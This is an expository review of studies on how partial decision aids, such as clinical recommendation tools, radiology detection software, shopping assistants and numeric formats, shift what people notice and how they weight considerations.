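Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, ran an online experiment with 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician read 17 short descriptions of patients with depression and chose a drug for each patient. Twelve of the descriptions came with a recommended drug and a list of the top five options, and the other five came without help.

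Each option had two scores beside it. One was the chance that the patient would still be taking the drug after three months, which Jacobs and colleagues call stability, and the other was the risk that she would stop. The researchers made up these scores so that they could control when the advice was wrong. They told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, so that nobody would form a view of one model's accuracy.

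Five experienced specialists in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score on each case was the specialists' most common rating of the drug she picked. In eight of the 12 assisted cases the tool recommended a drug the specialists rated best, and in the other four it recommended one they rated poor, so always following it would have earned an average score of 0.667.

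| Advice on the screen | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| Incorrect recommendation | 0.299 |
| All recommendations together | 0.356 |

Incorrect advice clearly did harm, while the benefit of correct advice was too small to rule out chance. If the clinicians who switched to the recommended drug would otherwise have scored the average of 0.357, switching to a poor drug lowered their scores by 0.357 and switching to the best drug raised them by 0.643. The overall drop of 0.058 with incorrect advice then implies that about 16% switched, and the overall rise of 0.027 with correct advice implies that only about 4% did. These percentages have wide margins of error, and the clinicians who switched may not have been average.

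Clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. The unfamiliar clinicians also tended to score better. If they were already good at choosing, correct advice could improve their choices less and incorrect advice could worsen them more, which might explain part of the imbalance.

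The experiment measures whether clinicians agreed with the tool and with the specialists, not how much weight they gave each consideration. Each description gave the patient's age and job, how long she had been depressed, a drug that had already failed, one medical reason to avoid certain drugs and one irrelevant medical condition. The descriptions left out price and the patient's wishes, so the experiment could not show whether the tool led clinicians to neglect them. A clinician who picked a drug because it was cheap, or because her own patients tolerate it well, would have scored lower if the specialists preferred another. The scoring has the same weakness as comparisons that count a judge's mercy as bad prediction.

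The incorrect recommendations come closest to testing a weight shift, because they set the tool's prediction against a medical objection. One patient had heart disease caused by high blood pressure, which makes the antidepressant venlafaxine a worse choice for him. In the incorrect version, the tool ranked venlafaxine first, with a stability of at least 0.70. A clinician who remembered the objection but chose venlafaxine because of the high score would have let the covered consideration outweigh an omitted one. Clinicians who forgot the heart disease, or assumed the software had allowed for it, would have made the same choice without changing their weights, and the data cannot show which of these reasons led to the choice.

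Some recommendations came with an explanation listing four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to the prediction. With this explanation, the average score under incorrect advice fell to 0.262, and this was the only version significantly worse than no advice. Seeing the history on the screen may have led clinicians to assume that the tool had taken all of it into account. Another version showed prescribing rules of thumb, including reasons to avoid a drug, and the average score under incorrect advice was 0.327. The differences among the versions were too small to be sure of, so this interpretation is tentative.

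Patients stop taking drugs because of side effects and cost as well as because the drugs don't work, so a stability score that accurately predicts who will stay on a drug already reflects some of what the tool appears to leave out. A clinician who saw a high stability score and then marked the drug down for its usual side effects might count them twice. However, the score can't reflect how a particular patient feels about those side effects unless her records reveal it.

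### Sepsis advice that clinicians took apart

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Intensive-care staff treat it with antibiotics, fluids through a drip, and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They often disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor to give and in what order. A research model called the AI Clinician recommends doses of both every four hours. It covers one outcome, survival, but not antibiotics or how much treatment a patient would want.

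The model sorts patients into 750 groups according to vital signs, laboratory results and similar data. Each of its 25 possible actions combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. It uses past records to estimate which action gives each group the best chance of survival, allowing for what is likely to happen in later four-hour periods. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the model from the records of 18,143 intensive-care patients and tested it with clinicians.

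Twenty-four clinicians from one American hospital system, 15 of them senior doctors, each assessed four real but anonymous patients over a video call while thinking aloud. They decided whether to increase, reduce or leave alone the fluids and the vasopressor. They received no advice for the first patient. For the next three, they saw the model's recommendation, first on its own, then with the factors behind it, and finally with a chart comparing five possible treatments. Sivaraman and colleagues chose moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done.

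Participants who saw the software's advice matched it on both treatments 42% of the time, compared with 33% for those who had not yet seen any. With so few decisions, that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants agreed with the senior doctors' usual choice less often with the advice (50%) than without it (63%). But only six of the 36 decisions that departed from that choice matched the software's plan completely.

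In the recordings, seven of the 24 clinicians never let the advice affect a decision, three accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two always accepted some part of it. The remaining 12 weighed its parts separately, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. These clinicians agreed with the advice on one treatment but not the other in 14 of their 36 decisions. Some accepted both treatments but gave the fluids first and kept the vasopressor in reserve. Others followed the direction of the advice but not the dose, because the model's fluid doses could be tiny by their standards. One said that 75 millilitres over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her".

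One doctor welcomed the doses, as long as the general direction looked right, because they left one less decision to make. That is a sensible way to use a partial aid. Clinicians also had reasons for doubt outside the model's data. Eleven of the 24 said they would next examine the patient, for example by raising the legs to see whether more fluid would help the heart, or by using ultrasound. Like the child-protection workers, they knew what information the tool lacked, but unlike those workers they could not collect it, because the study gave them only the records the model had.

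The advice could still draw attention to what it covered. One clinician who stayed with fluids said the advice had prompted more thought about vasopressors than usual. Participants also rated cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they saw the chart of five treatments than when they had no advice. This looks different from Larimer County, where a score seemed to free workers to think about other things. But participants always saw the case without advice first and the chart last, so fatigue or a growing awareness of the difficulties may explain part of the increase.

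Like the antidepressant experiment, this one measures agreement rather than the weight clinicians give each consideration, although it also records spoken reasons. Most of the reasons that Sivaraman and colleagues quote concern whether fluids or vasopressors would work, so they are disagreements about the consideration the tool covers. The answer sheet offered only the two treatments the tool covered, so it could not have shown whether a clinician's attention had drifted from the antibiotics. The patient descriptions were also too sparse to reveal a doctor giving survival more weight and the burden of treatment less.

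Neither experiment therefore shows whether a tool changes how much weight clinicians give to each consideration. As with judges, the best test would check whether seeing the tool reduces the influence of the considerations it omits, when people's beliefs about the one it covers are held constant. This test would be easier to run with clinicians than with judges, because researchers could randomly vary a drug's price and the patient's wishes from case to case and show an efficacy estimate in only half of the cases.

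The same test would suit chatbots that advise doctors or patients. *Deflecting the Value Compass* found that people's priorities shifted, but those people were not choosing treatments. A chatbot can discuss cost when somebody raises it, so the test would need to measure whether people still raise cost, and whether it still affects their decisions, after they have received confident advice about efficacy.

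### Searching an image that software has already marked

Computer-aided detection is software that marks suspicious places on a medical image for a person to check. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, studied how such marks affect visual search. The 47 volunteers, who were not trained radiologists, searched noisy images for a target, some with marks that pointed to most of the targets and some with no marks. In the first of two experiments, the marks helped people find the marked targets, but people missed unmarked targets more often than they did without marks. The second experiment found neither a clear benefit nor a clear cost. In both experiments, people who had marks looked at a smaller part of the image.

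The unmarked targets in this study were of the same kind as the marked ones, so a more accurate program would have missed fewer of them. Greater accuracy would not help with findings outside a program's scope. For example, even a perfect detector of lung nodules would leave a broken rib unmarked.

Eye screening at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark is an example of this second problem. The hospital uses software to check photographs of the retina from people with diabetes. The software looks for small bulges in the blood vessels and for bleeding, both signs of diabetic eye disease, and colours each image green, yellow or red according to how many it finds. Bach and colleagues interviewed seven of the hospital's eye doctors and watched three of them at work for about four hours each. One doctor had come across a large tumour in an image that the software had labelled green. The label was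 correct for the signs the software checks, which do not include tumours.

The doctors knew about the limits but still reacted to the colours. They generally spent about 15 seconds on an image, but about 5 seconds when all of a patient's images were green. The shorter time does not by itself prove that they looked less carefully, because healthy images are quicker to read anyway. One doctor, otherwise critical of the software, said that the colours made no difference unless everything was green. Some were unsure what the yellow label meant.

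*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* is a larger study of chest X-rays and allows a better comparison. In it, 11 radiologists read 18,680 X-rays over four months, with the software's results visible for two months and hidden for two. When the software had found nothing, they took 10.8 seconds with the result visible and 13.1 seconds with it hidden. When it had found something, visibility made little difference (18.6 seconds against 18.4). Seeing a clear result therefore made the radiologists read faster, even though such a result covers only certain findings.

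In *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, the program was not trained to detect enlarged hearts, hernias that push part of the stomach into the chest, or widening of the space between the lungs, so these can remain on an X-ray it reports as clear. The two studies may not have used the same product, and faster reading does not necessarily mean missed findings. The time saved was also small, about 1.5 seconds per X-ray overall. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review from late 2026, calculates a saving of 7.8 hours over the whole study and concludes that a clear AI result cannot by itself rule out important findings.

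### What happens when the software is silent

Researchers have measured the effect of a tool's missed findings on its users most directly in breast screening. For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged mammograms first without AI, then with it about six weeks later. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, which appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. When the software had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers without AI.

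These figures do not describe ordinary screening. The software was right in many of the 60 cases in the final set, but it gave a wrong suggestion in 28, far more than a screening service would tolerate. Readers also correctly cleared healthy women more often with the software than without it, even when it had raised a false alarm (39% against 21%). The study therefore shows how much the software can influence readers when it wrongly flags nothing, but not whether it makes screening as a whole better or worse.

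Readers' eye movements changed surprisingly little. On cancers that the software had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI, against 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds, against 0.56. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the search changed only when the software was wrong. Reductions of 4% to 6% look too small to explain a fall of 32 percentage points in detection. Either readers did not look at a few crucial places, which the averages don't show, or they often looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless.

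Some evidence supports the second possibility, that a mark or its absence can affect a reader's judgement even after she has found the mass. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* separates finding a mass on a mammogram from deciding whether it is cancer. In one of its experiments, people were more likely to find a cancer but call it benign when the software's mark was wrong. The same laboratory has found this effect in some experiments and not in others.

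Marks on an image do not always narrow a radiologist's search. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found that radiologists reading mammograms with AI spent longer on the lesions, covered less of the breast, and were more accurate. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found that radiologists covered more of the image when reading chest X-rays with marks. Three radiologists each read 180 images twice, once with boxes drawn around suspected nodules and once without. With a correct box, they found the nodule sooner, spent about 5 seconds longer on the image, and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

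That result is only partly reassuring. The readers always saw the boxes in the first session, so they may have searched less in the second because they were more used to the task. They were instructed to assess only the lungs, so the experiment could not detect neglect of the heart or the bones. It also measured the wider search only where a box had correctly marked a nodule.

In 12 images, the nodule had no box. One of the three readers found the nodule in eight of these images when reading without boxes, but in only two when reading with them. The other two readers did slightly better with the boxes. Twelve images is a small sample, but the difference suggests that an average across readers can hide one who has largely stopped searching independently. That reader had also agreed with the software in nearly 95% of all cases, so a hospital might be able to identify such readers from its own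 records.

A similar effect may occur in colonoscopy. In a commentary, the American College of Gastroenterology (2025) cites a study in which people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes a shorter distance when software marked polyps. This could mean their search was efficient or incomplete. The College links the finding to a separate study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised by HMP Global Learning Network. After doctors began using the software, the share of their unassisted colonoscopies in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

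Budzyń and colleagues observed doctors rather than randomly assigning them to use the software, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to the drop. The software looks for these growths, so the drop is a loss of skill at the task it covers. If it is real, the findings that the software omits become more worrying, because doctors whose own searching has weakened for growths can hardly rely on that searching for everything else.

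The purpose of a scan can also narrow what radiologists look for. *Deep learning model for automatic detection of incidental adrenal abnormalities* discusses lung cancer screening scans, which also show the adrenal glands, just above the kidneys. Radiologists often fail to report adrenal abnormalities on these scans because they are concentrating on the lungs. A study of whether software causes missed findings therefore needs a comparison group without software. Otherwise, researchers will attribute to the software misses that would have happened without it. The paper proposes a program that detects adrenal abnormalities, which would help with the adrenal glands but not with other organs.

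### Missing a finding and discounting a wish

An eye doctor who misses a tumour because the software marked the image green has a false belief about something the software doesn't check. This is not an estimate effect, because she is right that there were no signs of diabetic damage. Nor is it a weight shift, because she would have treated the tumour as urgent if someone had pointed it out. A weight shift occurs when a clinician knows that her patient hates injections but prescribes them anyway, because she lets a slightly better predicted response count for more.

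Narrowed attention and changed weights can be hard to tell apart when the neglected matter is something a clinician has to ask about. Suppose an efficacy ranking settles a doctor's mind so quickly that she never finds out whether the patient can afford the drug. A researcher looking at her prescriptions would conclude that she cares less about cost than she used to, when in fact she has stopped asking about it. To tell which has happened, the researcher could show the price on the screen. If the doctor then chose the cheaper drug as often as she did before using the tool, the tool had narrowed her attention. If she still gave the price less influence than before, the tool had changed her weights.

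When software leaves a finding unmarked, it can also change the reader's threshold for acting on that finding without affecting her search. A reader who finds a small mass on a mammogram has to weigh the chance of cancer against the harm of recalling a healthy woman for more tests. If the software has not marked the mass, she may think cancer less likely. She may also feel safer not recalling the patient, because the missing mark would help her justify the decision if the mass turned out to be cancer. This second reaction comes from the fear of blame that McLaughlin and Spiess describe, which here makes recall less likely. Taib and colleagues recorded detections and eye movements, which cannot distinguish the effect of this fear from a change in belief.

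A clinician is more likely to notice that a decision aid has narrowed what she looks at than that it has narrowed which values she weighs. She won't notice at the time, because she cannot be aware of a tumour she has not seen. But she can notice that she is reading faster, as several of the Danish doctors did, and a colleague can look at the same image again. Later scans and biopsies will also show some of what she missed. Even with these clues, the doctors in Aalborg worried that opticians would trust a green label too much but did not express the same worry about themselves.

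A shift in values is harder to detect. The drug may work as predicted, and no later test will show that the patient would have preferred another. If she gives up on the injections, her notes may record only that she stopped treatment. The clinician's confidence is no guide either. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians made worse choices with incorrect advice, but their confidence hardly changed (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.67 without advice). A clinician could check whether the prescription fits what the patient told her, provided that she asked and wrote the answer down before she looked at the prediction.

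## Shopping assistants that ask about only some product features

A risk score can change a judge's decision by giving her new information about the defendant or by drawing her attention to the one consideration it covers, and researchers struggle to tell these effects apart. Online shopping allows a cleaner test, because a shopping assistant can ask about some features of a product and not others without telling the shopper anything new about any of them.

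Consumer researchers Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray published such a test in 2003 and describe it in a chapter of Haugtvedt, Machleit and Yalch's *Online Consumer Psychology* (2005). The assistants they study ask shoppers what they want and return a list of products sorted by how well each fits their answers. General Motors offered one that asked car buyers about body type, acceleration, fuel economy and budget. Häubl and Trifts had found earlier that such assistants can help people make better decisions with less effort.

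### The tent experiment

Participants in a laboratory shopped for a backpacking tent in an online store, all with the help of an assistant. The assistant asked one group only how much they cared about weight and warranty, and the other group only how much they cared about durability and the fabric of the fly (the tent's outer cover). It then ranked all the tents using those two answers, but shoppers could still look at any tent in the store.

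Häubl and Murray inferred people's preferences from the tents they chose, which works only if the choice forces a trade-off. They therefore built two versions of the store, one in which lighter tents were less durable and one in which they were more durable.

In the store with trade-offs, the vast majority of shoppers chose a tent that was better on the features the assistant had asked about. In the other store, the questions did not affect what people chose.

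The second result does not show that those shoppers' weights stayed the same. Suppose one tent scores 8 for lightness and 4 for durability, and another scores 4 and 8. A shopper who weights the two features equally rates both tents at 6. If a question about lightness leads her to weight lightness at 0.55 and durability at 0.45, the lighter tent wins by 6.2 to 5.8. But if one tent scores 8 on both features and the other scores 4 on both, the first wins whatever her weights are.

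### What the assistant did not tell anyone

Green and Chen had to recruit a separate group of predictors because their score changed how risky people thought a defendant was. The tent study didn't need one, because asking about weight doesn't tell shoppers how heavy any tent is, and leaving out durability doesn't make a tent seem flimsier. Shoppers in both groups had the same facts about the same tents, so a difference in what they bought is hard to explain by a change in how they estimated the tents' features.

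The order of the list is a weaker point in the design. In the store with trade-offs, shoppers whom the assistant had asked about weight saw the lightest tents at the top. Shoppers looked at only about eight to ten tents on average, so some may have bought a light tent because they stopped before they reached the durable ones, even if they cared no more about weight than before.

In a follow-up test after the shopping trip, participants chose between pairs of tents without an assistant or ranked list. Those whom the assistant had influenced showed a 48% greater preference for the features it had covered than for the ones it had left out. If that figure compares shares of choices, the split was about 60 to 40. List order cannot have directly caused this preference, because the test had no list.

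The assistant may have influenced later choices indirectly, through the purchase. Häubl and Murray cite research by Muthukrishnan and Kardes in which people's first choice led them to form a tentative theory of why the chosen product's features mattered. Someone who has just picked a light tent from the top of a list may keep believing that lightness matters most in a tent. Adding a third group that answered the assistant's questions and went straight to the pairs without shopping would show whether the questions alone can produce the effect.

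The effect on the tent shoppers persisted, whereas in *Deflecting the Value Compass* the shift in people's priorities after talking to a chatbot had faded by the next task. That task was a new decision, while the tent shoppers were still choosing tents. A change in preferences about one kind of product may last longer than a change in general priorities, but neither study shows how much of either change would remain after a month.

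### Three explanations for the effect

Häubl and Murray propose three ways in which leaving features out could change what people want. The first is priming. A question about weight makes shoppers think about weight, and they then give it more importance without noticing. They cite an experiment by Mandel and Johnson in which people shopped for a sofa after seeing a web page with either pennies or clouds in the background. Those who saw pennies preferred cheaper, less comfortable sofas. Priming usually fades quickly, so it does not easily explain the later choices between pairs, although a person who has thought about a primed preference may keep it.

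The format of the list could also have affected what people chose. When a display sorts products by one feature, people find that feature easier to use and rely on it more, as Russo found with unit prices in 1977. This might explain the purchases but not the later choices between pairs, unless the purchases had changed people's preferences.

The remaining explanation is that shoppers assume a well-informed retailer asks about whatever matters most to buyers, and revise their own preferences to match. *DISCERN* raises a concern about the same assumption. This explanation accounts well for why the effect persists, because a shopper who has come to believe that weight matters in a tent will still believe it when the assistant is gone.

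Häubl and Murray think only this explanation accounts for the difference between the two stores. They argue that shoppers who see that the lightest tents are also the most durable realise that any feature will lead them to a good tent, so they learn nothing useful from the assistant's selection. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as the example with two 8s and two 4s shows, a change in weights would not alter the choice in that store, whether it came from priming, the list or an inference.

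The experiment also varied the reason shoppers were given for the assistant's choice of features. Some were told that the features were important to other consumers, some that the selection was random, and some that other consumers thought the features unimportant but that the features deserved some attention.

| Reason given for the choice of features | Average search time | Tents examined |
|---|---|---|
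| Important to other consumers | 62.7 seconds | 7.75 |
| Random | 81.9 seconds | 9.00 |
| Unimportant to other consumers | 83.6 seconds | 9.64 |

People who believed that the assistant had asked about the right things searched for about a quarter less time than those who thought the selection was random. This supports the idea that shoppers draw conclusions from what an assistant covers. But if they do, the features it asks about should also have less influence on which tent people buy when they think the selection was random, and search time doesn't measure that. The last group's results are also hard to interpret, because the instruction to give the features some attention could itself have increased the weight people gave them.

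### Who chooses the features

Commercial assistants leave features out because products have too many to ask about and questionnaires need to be short. Developers also prefer features that all the products share and that they can express as numbers. The preference for numbers may have a further effect on shoppers' judgement, since people can treat numbers and words differently even when both are on the screen.

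A seller may also want to play down a feature. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* is named for assistants that help buyers while steering them on a seller's behalf. Shoppers know that a sales clerk may do this but take the clerk's advice anyway, because they expect to be able to allow for the bias. Häubl and Murray doubt that they can, citing evidence that people overestimate their ability to resist influences on their decisions. Green and Chen's participants, who reported no change in their priorities, may have made the same mistake.

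### A single score for drug insurance

*How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) reports a randomised trial of online advice for older Americans choosing prescription drug insurance, a larger decision than choosing a backpacking tent in a laboratory store. Private companies sell this insurance, and Medicare, the public health programme for older people, subsidises it. In late 2016, when the trial ran, people in California could choose among 22 plans from 10 insurers. Premiums averaged $66 a month, and deductibles, the amounts a person pays before cover begins, ranged from nothing to $400. Plans also differed in the drugs they covered, the pharmacies they used and the quality of their service.

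One group saw personalised information about each plan's features. A second group saw the same kind of information plus an expert score that an algorithm had calculated for each plan. A control group saw neither. Information alone changed which plans people chose, and adding the expert score changed their choices more.

The score combined a plan's features with a judgement about how much each feature should count. It was still a partial decision aid because it left out how much the particular shopper cared about each feature. An older woman who would pay extra to keep using the pharmacist she knows and one who wants the lowest possible bill would get recommendations based on the same priorities.

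In a 2022 revision of the paper, Bundorf and colleagues use the two versions of the advice to separate two effects. The first, which they call learning, is a change in what people believe about the plans and corresponds to the estimate effect. The second, interpretation, is a change in how people think the plans' features should be valued and corresponds to the weight shift. The score added a good deal to the effect of the information. It would have added little if people had been wrong only about the features, because accurate information would have corrected them. When Bundorf and colleagues fitted a model of how people choose plans, they found errors of both kinds. They estimate that these errors led about a quarter of the people in this market to forgo substantial benefits.

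The extra effect could have other explanations. A person may not take in a table of 22 plans, and a single score may convey the same facts more effectively, in which case she has learned from it. She may also stop weighing the features and pick the plan with the highest score, in which case her preferences have not changed but she has not used them.

A change in the weights people give to features might also be a correction. Suppose one plan costs $30 a month with a $400 deductible, and an otherwise identical plan costs $66 a month with no deductible. The second costs $432 more a year in premiums, so it is more expensive even for someone who pays the whole deductible. A person who chooses it because she dislikes deductibles has probably given them too much weight, and a score that led her to choose the other plan would have helped her. But the value of a familiar pharmacist can't be calculated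 this way, and on that question the algorithm's judgement replaces hers.

Bundorf and colleagues worry about this loss of variety, because even simple advice moved people towards more uniform choices. They warn that learning the weights from similar customers' choices, one apparent remedy, would also copy those customers' mistakes.

The people in the trial may have been harder to influence than most. Bundorf and colleagues used the results to predict how everyone they had invited would respond, and found that those likely to respond most were the least likely to sign up. About 80% of the people who signed up used the tool, and these users were already more inclined to switch plans. If Medicare showed such a score to everyone by default, it could therefore affect people's choices more than it did in the trial.

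### AI assistants and the products they place side by side

Shopping assistants built on language models can discuss any feature a shopper mentions. Amazon's assistant, Rufus, answers questions and suggests alternatives, and ChatGPT writes buying guides. Generative AI tools sent about eight times as many visits to American retail websites during the 2025 holiday season as a year earlier, though from a low base, according to Adobe figures cited in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026).

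Research on such assistants often doesn't measure how much importance shoppers give each feature. Guo and colleagues summarise studies in which voice assistants increased spending and AI-enhanced search increased purchases. Neither measure would reveal a shift in importance, because a shopper can spend the same amount on a tent while caring more about its weight than before.

The November 2026 paper by Guo and colleagues is about weights, but it uses a mathematical model and no data from shoppers. The model assumes three products of high, middle and low quality, which cost nothing to make. A different firm makes each one and charges every shopper the same price. An online platform sells two of them, and shoppers without AI compare only those two. An AI assistant has access to all three and exact data on how much each shopper would pay for quality, and it recommends the two that are best for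 her.

The model also assumes that shoppers give extra weight to whichever attribute stands out among the options in front of them, as in the salience theory that Bordalo and colleagues set out in 2013. A simple version of this rule shows how an accurate recommendation can do harm. Suppose that the attribute with the larger proportional difference stands out, and that the other counts for only 60% of its proper value. The prices below are illustrative, and the firms in the model would not necessarily set them.

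| | Worth to the shopper | Price | True gain | Gain as she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the assistant** | | | | |
| High quality | $100 | $60 | $40 | $64 |
| Low quality | $30 | $20 | $10 | $18 |
| **With the assistant** | | | | |
| High quality | $100 | $56 | $44 | $4 |
| Middle quality | $80 | $42 | $38 | $6 |

Without the assistant, the shopper sees that the high-quality product is 3.3 times as good as its rival and 3 times as expensive, so quality stands out and she buys it. The assistant then shows it beside the middle product. Compared with that product, it is 1.25 times as good but 1.33 times as expensive, so price stands out and she switches to the middle product. Her gain falls from $40 to $38, even though the assistant ranked the products correctly and the high-quality product had become $4 cheaper.

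Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. Some shoppers lose this way even when shoppers as a whole are better off. The assistant covers both price and quality, so the shift comes from the pair of products it displays. A partial decision aid could therefore distort a choice through the options it shows together as well as the features it covers.

The result depends heavily on which theory of attention is correct. Under a rival theory called focusing, people give extra weight to whichever difference is worth more to them. The quality difference between the two recommended products is worth $20 to the shopper and the price difference is $14, so she would give extra weight to quality and still choose the better product. Only experiments with shoppers can show which theory describes them.

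In another version of the model, an AI agent picks the product and asks the shopper only to approve the purchase. This removes the distorted comparison, though firms may respond by changing their prices. It works because the agent in the model already knows what the shopper values. A real agent would have to either ask her or assume a set of weights for her, as in the drug-insurance score. If it asked, its questions would determine which features count, as they did for the tents.

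## What happens when some considerations have numbers and others have words

The shopping assistant in the tent experiment left some features out of its questions. In many other settings, people can see every consideration, but only one is given as a number. A judge may read a risk score of 40% on the same page as a paragraph about the defendant's children. If people give a consideration more weight simply because it comes as a number, an aid could shift their judgement even when they overlook nothing.

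### Tribe's objection to mathematics in trials

Lawyers worried about this long before courts had risk scores. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, opposed a proposal by Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley to have expert witnesses help jurors apply Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In their example, someone has stabbed a woman to death. She had quarrelled violently with her boyfriend the night before, and the knife bears a palm print like his, of a kind that occurs about once in a thousand cases. Suppose a juror thought there was a 25% chance that the boyfriend did it before she heard about the print. By Finkelstein and Fairley's method, she should now put the chance at

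0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.001) = 99.7%

The 1 in this formula means that a guilty boyfriend would certainly have left such a print, and the 0.001 means that only coincidence could put one there if he was innocent. Tribe objected that the killer might have worn gloves or wiped the knife, and that someone might have framed the boyfriend. If the chances of a guilty man leaving no matching print and of a frame-up are each 10%, the probability of guilt drops from 99.7% to about 75%.

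Tribe suspected that Finkelstein and Fairley had missed these possibilities because they were awkward to fit into the formula, and he doubted that jurors would do better. He described the habit as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist". He argued that putting numbers on only some factors could well lead to more mistakes than putting numbers on none.

Gloves and frame-ups, like the palm print, bear on who used the knife. A juror who forgets them ends up with a false belief, but she hasn't changed how much weight she gives each consideration. A murder verdict also depends on whether the killer meant to cause death, and the palm print is no evidence about that. Tribe predicted that a juror's "eyes are likely to return quickly to that imposing number on the board", so that she would focus on identity and neglect intent. This comes closer to a change in weight, but Tribe had no experiments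 to support his prediction.

Thompson and Schumann (1987) noted that legal commentators disagreed about whether jurors would make too much of statistics or too little. Most of the evidence suggests they make too little of them. Kaye and Koehler (1991) reviewed studies of mock jurors in *Can Jurors Understand Probabilistic Evidence?* and concluded that people tend to underweight statistical evidence when they also have other kinds of evidence. Nance and Morris found the same tendency with forensic matches in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, a large study of people from an Illinois jury pool. These studies are good evidence against the fear that a number will overwhelm everything else a juror knows about who committed the crime, but they do not test whether the number distracts her from the question of intent.

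### The same facts in different formats

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) report 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 people. Nearly all of them offered a choice in which one option was better on one feature and worse on another. The researchers randomly varied which feature appeared as a number and which appeared as words, icons or a bar. Across the experiments, people were more likely to choose an option when the feature it was better on appeared as a number, a pattern the researchers call quantification fixation.

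In the hotel experiment, 1,000 people chose between a hotel rated 3 at $100 a night and one rated 5 at $400. Some saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as cash symbols, while others saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as stars. When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% of people chose the better, more expensive hotel, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers.

Cash symbols are an imperfect substitute for prices, because the step from $100 to $400 may feel larger than the step from one symbol to four. Chang and colleagues therefore tried other formats. In one experiment, people chose between two candidates for a summer internship, with grades shown as either letters or percentage ranges. People chose the candidate with the better management grade 83.8% of the time when that grade was a percentage range and 68.9% of the time when it was a letter, even though most people readily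 understand letter grades.

The promotion experiment is the most useful for judging how much a number distorts a choice, because it also included groups who saw everything in the same format. Two thousand people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70% chance of staying with the company, and the other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. The verbal versions were "almost certain", "likely", "very good chance" and "highly likely", and participants had a key that gave the percentage for each phrase.

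| Chance of advancing | Chance of staying | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Words | 32.7% |
| Numbers | Numbers | 27.9% |
| Numbers | Words | 44.2% |
| Words | Numbers | 21.8% |

The two groups with a uniform format made similar choices, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Giving only one of the probabilities as a number moved people towards the engineer who was better on it.

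One engineer leads by 15 points on advancing and the other by 20 points on staying. In a weighted sum, the engineer more likely to advance scores higher only if advancing gets more than about 57% of the total weight. All four groups had the same facts, so the format seems to have changed how many people gave advancing that much weight.

### A choice with money at stake

Most of these choices were hypothetical, but in one experiment participants hired a real person. They chose between two online workers who had each played three ten-question games, on trivia, maths and judging angles. Participants earned 5 cents for every trivia question their chosen worker had answered correctly, but they saw only the workers' maths and angle scores, one as a number and the other as a partly filled bar.

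People chose the worker with the better maths score 66.5% of the time when the maths score was shown as a number and 54.5% of the time when the angles score was. Maths scores happened to predict trivia scores better, so people who saw maths as a number earned more on average, 28 cents against 26.

Under Hullman and colleagues' standard, we cannot call any individual hire a mistake, because participants did not know which game was the better guide. But whether a score appears as a digit or a bar has nothing to do with how much trivia a worker knows, so nothing in the task justifies the 12-point difference between the groups.

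Chang and colleagues also asked 701 people, in person, which of two environmental charities should receive a real dollar, and found a shift of about 15 points. They tried to repeat this through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, but recruited only 236 of the 1,000 people they wanted. The shift was similar (48.3% against 35.6%), but in so small a sample, a difference of that size could plausibly be due to chance.

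### Why numbers might count for more

Chang and colleagues think the main cause is that numbers are easier to compare. It is easy to see that 90% is 20 points more than 70%, but the distance between "likely" and "highly likely" takes more effort to judge, even with a key. People respond more strongly to differences they can grasp easily, so they rely more on the feature given in numbers.

If this is right, the effect should shrink when the numbers are hard to compare. Chang and colleagues tested this by asking 2,000 people which of two proposed parks a city should fund. One park scored 75 out of 100 for benefit to the community and 25 for efficiency, and the other scored the reverse. With round numbers, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park when benefit was numeric and 75.0% when efficiency was. When the same scores were written as 51/68 and 23/92, 72.7% chose it when benefit was numeric and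 78.4% when efficiency was. Putting a consideration in numbers no longer gave it more weight, and may even have given it less.

A second version with different scores gave a weaker result. Chang and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* reports that awkward fractions reduced the effect from about 34 points to about 25. So hard-to-read numbers weaken the effect, but by an amount that varies a good deal. The reason may also be simpler, since someone who can't work out what 51/68 amounts to has less information than someone who sees 75/100.

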